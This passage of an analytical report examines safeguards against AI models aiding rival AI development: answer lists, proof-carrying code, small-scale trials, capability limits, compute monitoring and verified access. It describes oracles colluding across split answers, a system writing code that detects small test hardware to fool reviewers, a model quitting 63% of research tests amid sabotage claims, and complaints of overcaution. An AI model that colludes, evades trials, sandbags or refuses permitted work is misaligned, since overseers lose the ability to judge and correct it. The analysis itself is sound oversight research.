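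Critics suspected a commercial motive. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the hidden policy strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". The LessWrong post compares the policy to pulling up a ladder, because academics and open-source developers would find it harder to catch up. It also cites Anthropic's consumer terms, which forbid customers to build competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Under a broad reading, that clause could cover even a spam filter built by a student.

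Anthropic's stated safety reason for the screen is to avoid speeding up developers who build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. The screen may well have helped to do this. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the South China Morning Post that Chinese developers might find it nearly impossible to use Fable 5 to accelerate their own models, although they had routinely got round Anthropic's earlier restrictions on China. Opus 5 presumably made the limits on Fable 5 much less of an obstacle by the end of July.

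A company can have both a safety reason and a commercial reason for the same rule. Outsiders can't know its motives, but they can check whether the rule fits the safety reason. If the problem is weak safeguards, a rival with strong safeguards should be able to get help, but the contractual ban makes no such exception. The label customers see on a blocked request also matches the contract. Anthropic defines the category as help with "competing AI models", which its commercial terms restrict, and the definition doesn't mention danger.

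In other fields, Anthropic has begun to make exceptions for particular users rather than for whole topics. A verification programme gives life scientists more permissive biology safeguards, and people who defend computer systems can apply for a similar programme covering the Opus models. Anthropic says it plans to consider further exceptions for biology and cyberdefence, but it lists none for AI research, so a safety researcher and a rival laboratory that ask Fable for the same training code can expect the same fallback.

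## What can be checked besides the text of the output?

Besides reading an answer's text, companies and governments can check how much information the answer can hold, what a program provably does, or who is running very large training jobs.

| Measure | What someone checks | Where it helps when reading fails | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of answers | The list, before the system sees it | Disguised or inserted material | The system can't write anything new |
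| Proof with the output | A proof about the program's behaviour | Functions hidden in ordinary software | Someone has to state the property exactly |
| Small-scale trial | How well a proposed design learns | Designs too new or strange to judge by eye | Computing time, and doubt about larger sizes |
| Less ability in the source | The model's skills, once per model | Disguise, and projects split into pieces | Honest users lose the skill too |
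| Compute monitoring | Large training runs | Dangerous material from any source | Inspections, which small runs escape |
| Verified access | The user's identity and work | Identical requests from different people | Paperwork, and disputes over who qualifies |

### A fixed list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke call an oracle that chooses its answer from an approved list a "low-bandwidth" oracle. In the most extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". People review the list in advance, and a trivial program can then confirm that the answer is on it.

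A choice among 1,024 options carries

$\log_2 1024 = 10$

bits of information. A model's architecture takes far more. Two hundred lines of code with 40 characters each come to 8,000 characters, and at roughly two bits per character after good compression, that is 16,000 bits. The oracle can't fit a design like this into one answer, however clever it is and whatever it wants. Nor can it insert anything, although it can still choose a bad option on purpose.

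The limit fails if the list already contains the design. Suppose a laboratory lists 1,024 possible changes to its training recipe and asks the oracle which is best. If the gains follow a bell curve, the best of them is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. Testing all of them, at 45 minutes a run, would keep an eight-chip server busy for 32 days. One entry might be the transformer's division by √d_k, which is harmless among a thousand other suggestions but becomes valuable once the oracle picks it out. The reviewers therefore have to judge what someone could do if they knew which entry is best, though they can judge this without working out the answer themselves.

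A user could also get around the limit by asking many questions. They could number the possible ten-digit strings of zeros and ones from 1 to 1,024, then ask for a program's compressed code one string at a time. Each option would be meaningless by itself, but 1,600 answers would deliver all 16,000 bits. At one answer per second, that would take about 27 minutes. A company would have to limit the number of questions as well as the number of options, and enforce the limit across accounts.

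Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss a smaller version of this problem. Suppose the supervisors trust only messages of up to 5 bits, or 32 options, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can verify the first half, reward that oracle and shut it down before they start the next. If they can verify only the combined answer, the two oracles can cooperate on a dangerous message. The parts of a training recipe often can't be verified separately. For example, whether a step size for the optimiser is good depends on the batch size.

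An oracle that can only choose from a list can't do most of what people want from an AI. It could choose among 1,024 hospital timetables that somebody else had drawn up, but it couldn't write the scheduling program or explain its choice. Even grading the choice can be expensive. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest rewarding an oracle for picking a good research project by funding both its choice and a random project from the list, then comparing the two. The format suits a few important decisions with known options, but it wouldn't work for a general coding assistant.

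### A proof with the program

A screen can accept new code from a system if the code comes with evidence about what it does. George Necula described the standard arrangement in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). The recipient of a program publishes a safety policy, and the program's author sends the program with a mathematical proof that it obeys the policy. A small checker verifies the proof before the program runs, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the author or understand the program.

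An early example was the packet filter, a short program that an operating system runs to sort network messages. The policy let the filter read the message, let it write only to a small area of memory, and required it to finish.

Safeguarded AI, a research programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, applies a similar idea to AI that helps run systems such as power grids. The approach requires a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a proof that, according to the model, the AI's plan keeps risk below a set level.

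For the hospital's scheduling program, a screen could require proof that the code reads only the appointments table, never contacts the network, and stops within a billion operations. A hidden training loop would then be useless as delivered, because a billion operations is about one seven-billionth of the computation in the small GPT-2 training run. Unlike reading or testing, the proof also covers inputs that nobody tried.

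Writing proofs used to take too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of under 10,000 lines, took about 20 person-years. AI is quickly reducing that work. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the models put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into formal, checkable form in 30 hours during testing. A program's proof is a long text in which a system could insert material, so a cautious screen would check the proof, delete it and release only the program.

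Even if proofs take little effort, someone must still decide what to prove. The hospital's proof describes how one program behaves when it runs. But a reader could use the program's text to help build a successor, by raising the billion-operation limit or copying twenty useful lines into another program. A comment or an unused table could also contain a design, and the proof would still be valid. The screen could remove comments and unused tables, but the useful lines might be part of the working code.

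A more ambitious property would compare what a reader can build with and without the output. Let A be the output and L the code of some general learner. Write K(L) for the length of the shortest program that prints L, and K(L | A) for the length of the shortest one that prints L when it can also read A. The screen could then require, for every such learner,

$K(L) - K(L \mid A) \le b$

where b is a small allowance, perhaps 100 bits. This is a precise version of an answer's marginal contribution, and it is nearly useless in practice. To satisfy the screen, the author has to prove that no short program can turn A into L. Gregory Chaitin showed in the early 1970s that a sound proof system can't prove statements of this kind beyond a certain length, which depends on the system. So for a long enough L the required proof doesn't exist, even when A is a lunch menu.

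The definition also ignores time. A very short program can find an excellent design by trying every design up to a given size and keeping the best. The search might take longer than the age of the universe, but K measures only the program's length, so an excellent design can add almost nothing to K. Adding a time limit fixes this, but the author would then have to prove that no fast shortcut exists, and theorems of that sort are among the hardest to prove in computer science.

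Proof requirements are promising against hidden functions in narrow software, but much less so against openly requested training code, because that code does exactly what it is described as doing.

### A trial at small scale

Reviewers can test training code by running it. They train the proposed design and an established one on the same fixed set of data, using machines with no outside connection, then measure the results and delete the trained weights. They don't need to understand why the design works, which is an advantage because experts are bad at predicting results from descriptions.

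A trial can also partly measure how general a design is. Reviewers can train the same design on text, images and molecular data to see whether it is useful outside the subject the user mentioned. This test would have given an early warning about the transformer, but it would also flag many ordinary networks, because learning several kinds of data is no longer unusual.

Comparing the designs at one size is not enough, because some gains grow with scale. Training both designs with 10¹⁷, 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP would take about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, or a little over two hours on the eight-chip server from the GPT-2 example. A company that tested a hundred flagged designs a day would need about ten such servers running continuously. A frontier developer could easily afford this, but a customer would notice the wait.

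The extrapolation is the weak part. Suppose the new design saves computation by a factor of 1.2 at all three sizes, and each measurement has a typical error of 10%. Extending a straight line through the three points (on logarithmic scales) to 10²⁵ FLOP also gives an estimate of 1.2, but with a margin of error of about a factor of 2.6 either way. The true gain could be anything from 0.46, which would make the design a bad mistake, to 3.1, which would be worth more than tripling a laboratory's chips. Even this range assumes that the trend stays straight over six powers of ten that nobody has tested.

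Larger trials shrink the margin, but they cost more and bring the reviewers closer to building the system they are worried about. Measuring more carefully is a better first step, since halving the error in each measurement would reduce the margin to a factor of about 1.6.

A trial works well for a strange-looking design if the system that wrote it isn't trying to cheat. A cheating system could write code that counts the available chips and uses a plain method whenever there are only a few. Reviewers can make eight chips look like eight thousand to the program, but only if they anticipate this trick. A trial also needs something to train, so it can't assess a theorem about matrix multiplication or one fragment of a design whose other parts are in answers to other customers.

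### Less ability in the source

Proofs and trials take effort for every answer. A developer can instead examine the model once, before release, and try to make sure it lacks the dangerous skill.

Anthropic has used this approach in other subjects. According to *Claude Opus 5*, from Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, Opus 5 is weaker at offensive hacking and at tasks related to biological weapons, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. The model matched Fable 5 on many other tests and beat it on some. This suggests developers can hold back chosen skills without ruining a model, although Opus 5's smaller size probably also explains part of these weaknesses.

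The limit on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 extends the approach to AI research. *Claude Fable 5.2 et Mythos 5.2 lancés en même temps par Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported the limit on launch day, 9 November, so customers could know about it from the start. In a statement reported by 虎嗅网, Arbus said only that the limited skills, such as optimising chip kernels, were roughly level with Opus 5.5, and gave no test scores.

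A reference model is an imprecise measure of capability. Two models can get the same average score on a set of kernel problems even if one of them solves much harder problems, and the hardest problems matter most here. The limit is also not especially low, because it holds newer models at the level of Opus 5.5, which Anthropic already screens for frontier development.

A model can also score low because it gives up early. Kowalski's *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (2026) reports that, according to the system card, Mythos 5.2 gave up without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. Kowalski treats this as separate from the disclosed limit, and an evaluator can't tell from this figure alone whether the limit contributed. An evaluator would want the same figure for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

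But quitting makes it harder to tell whether a skill is missing. Suppose a model quits 63% of the time and succeeds in 80% of the tests it attempts. Its overall score is about 30%, which looks like weak ability. A user who finds an instruction that stops it quitting might get close to 80%. To claim that a model can't do something, a developer has to show that it still fails when people try hard to make it succeed, including by giving it some extra training.

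Arbus blamed "overcaution" for some of the November complaints. He said it also appears in models that never went through the limiting training, including Opus 5.5, which suggests that the limit doesn't cause it. The limit might still make it worse, and comparing how often it occurs in limited and unlimited models would settle that.

When the limit works, it prevents a lot that reading outputs would miss, because a model can't disguise a design it is unable to produce, slip one into a hospital's software, or assemble one over fifty requests. It also doesn't depend on a classifier that could be fooled. The difficulty is that related skills may still help build a successor. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as better at coding and reasoning than its predecessor, and says the model helped engineers complete software migrations that were otherwise infeasible. Much of the infrastructure for a large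 training run is difficult software engineering of this general kind. The agents that set the speedrun record succeeded by running thousands of fairly ordinary experiments, which a limit on architectural insight wouldn't necessarily stop.

The limit hinders all users, including safety researchers who need fast kernels. It also works only while no other company sells a model with the missing skill. Schirano's DoNotSabotage add-on shows that switching to another model takes little effort.

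### Monitoring large training runs

Anyone using a training recipe needs chips, so regulators can monitor the training itself. This would catch the use of dangerous material whether it came from an AI answer that a screen wrongly released, an unscreened open model, a leaked document or a human expert.

Existing laws mostly rely on developers to count their own computation. Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold for systemic risk or learning that it will. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Neither threshold is much help against a developer who doesn't report its computation.

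Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to catch one in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a Google DeepMind language model. It works roughly as follows:

1. Each advanced chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The fingerprint is a short code that identifies the weights without revealing them.
2. The developer keeps a record of every large training run, including the data, the settings and saved copies of the weights.
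3. An inspector picks chips at random, and the developer has to show which recorded run each fingerprint came from.
4. The inspector repeats a short stretch of that run to confirm that the record is genuine.

Governments would also have to track who owns the chips, since an inspector can't sample a chip that nobody knows about.

Random checks of registered chips work well against large training runs. Suppose a secret run uses 1% of the registered chips for three months, and inspectors check 100 random chips a month. The chance that all 300 checks miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, whether there are a hundred thousand registered chips or ten million. If the run uses only 0.1% of the chips, the chance of missing it is 74%.

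A later paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six largely independent verification approaches for states that don't trust each other. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If a state defeats one approach, another can still detect the violation. But Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to break them, and that the whole system needs protection against abuse by whoever runs it.

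Cheaper training weakens every version of this. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. If h is that halving time, then after t months a fixed threshold T permits a model that would originally have needed

$T \times 2^{t/h}$

If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every 8 months, a training run just under a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP can match an old run of 10²⁶ FLOP after about 27 months. If efficiency improved twice as fast, it would take about 13 months. An AI answer that halves the compute needed for training therefore directly weakens the threshold, because a run that needed just under 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP now fits below it.

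Lowering the threshold quickly increases the number of people regulators have to watch. At the speed of the GPT-2 example, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in a month takes about 1,400 eight-chip servers. Reaching 10²³ takes 14, which many universities and medium-sized companies could obtain. Distillation needs even less compute. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 20 billion tokens of another model's answers takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/800 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

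The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that would restrict some AI research as well as the scale of training. This would close part of the gap, but inspectors would then face the same difficulty of recognising dangerous research.

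Of these measures, compute monitoring is still the best backstop against a frontier-sized successor. It delays smaller ones, but each improvement in training methods shortens the delay.

### Verified access

Many of a screen's mistakes happen because it lacks information about who the user is. With verification, the user submits evidence of their identity, employer and project, somebody checks it, and the screen then applies looser rules to that user.

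Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists shows how checking users can work. Anthropic recently expanded it so that organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos as well as for looser safeguards on Fable.

A similar approach could greatly reduce the mistakes in screening AI research. In the earlier example of 10 million requests, the screen blocked 2,700 of the 3,000 dangerous requests and 10,000 harmless ones, all about training AI models. If verified organisations send 90% of those harmless requests and 5% of the dangerous ones, and the screen exempts those organisations, it blocks about 1,000 harmless requests and 2,565 dangerous ones. Precision rises from 21% to 72%, while recall falls only from 90% to 85.5%.

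The 5% is a guess, and the result depends on it. An employee might misuse the company's access, or a thief might steal the login, and a verified account is more useful to either of them than an ordinary one. Continuing to monitor verified users and withdrawing access for misuse would deter an employee more than a thief.

Much of the work of verification falls on applicants. A large institute has lawyers and a compliance office to fill in the forms, while a student or an independent researcher may have only a project to show. Some of the most useful outside work on AI comes from such people, and verification could easily leave them wrongly flagged as often as before.

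Deciding who qualifies is also harder in AI than in biology. Anthropic doesn't compete with vaccine laboratories, and nearly everyone agrees that vaccine research is worth doing. In AI research, the applicants with the greatest need for training infrastructure are Anthropic's competitors, and the concern is how safely they will handle the model they build. A fair programme would judge applicants on their safeguards and so would admit a careful rival. A company has little commercial reason to do that, so an independent body would probably be a better judge.

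Verifying users also can't give a model capabilities that were left out of its training. A safety researcher who gained access to Mythos 5.2 would still get kernels about as good as those Opus 5.5 writes.
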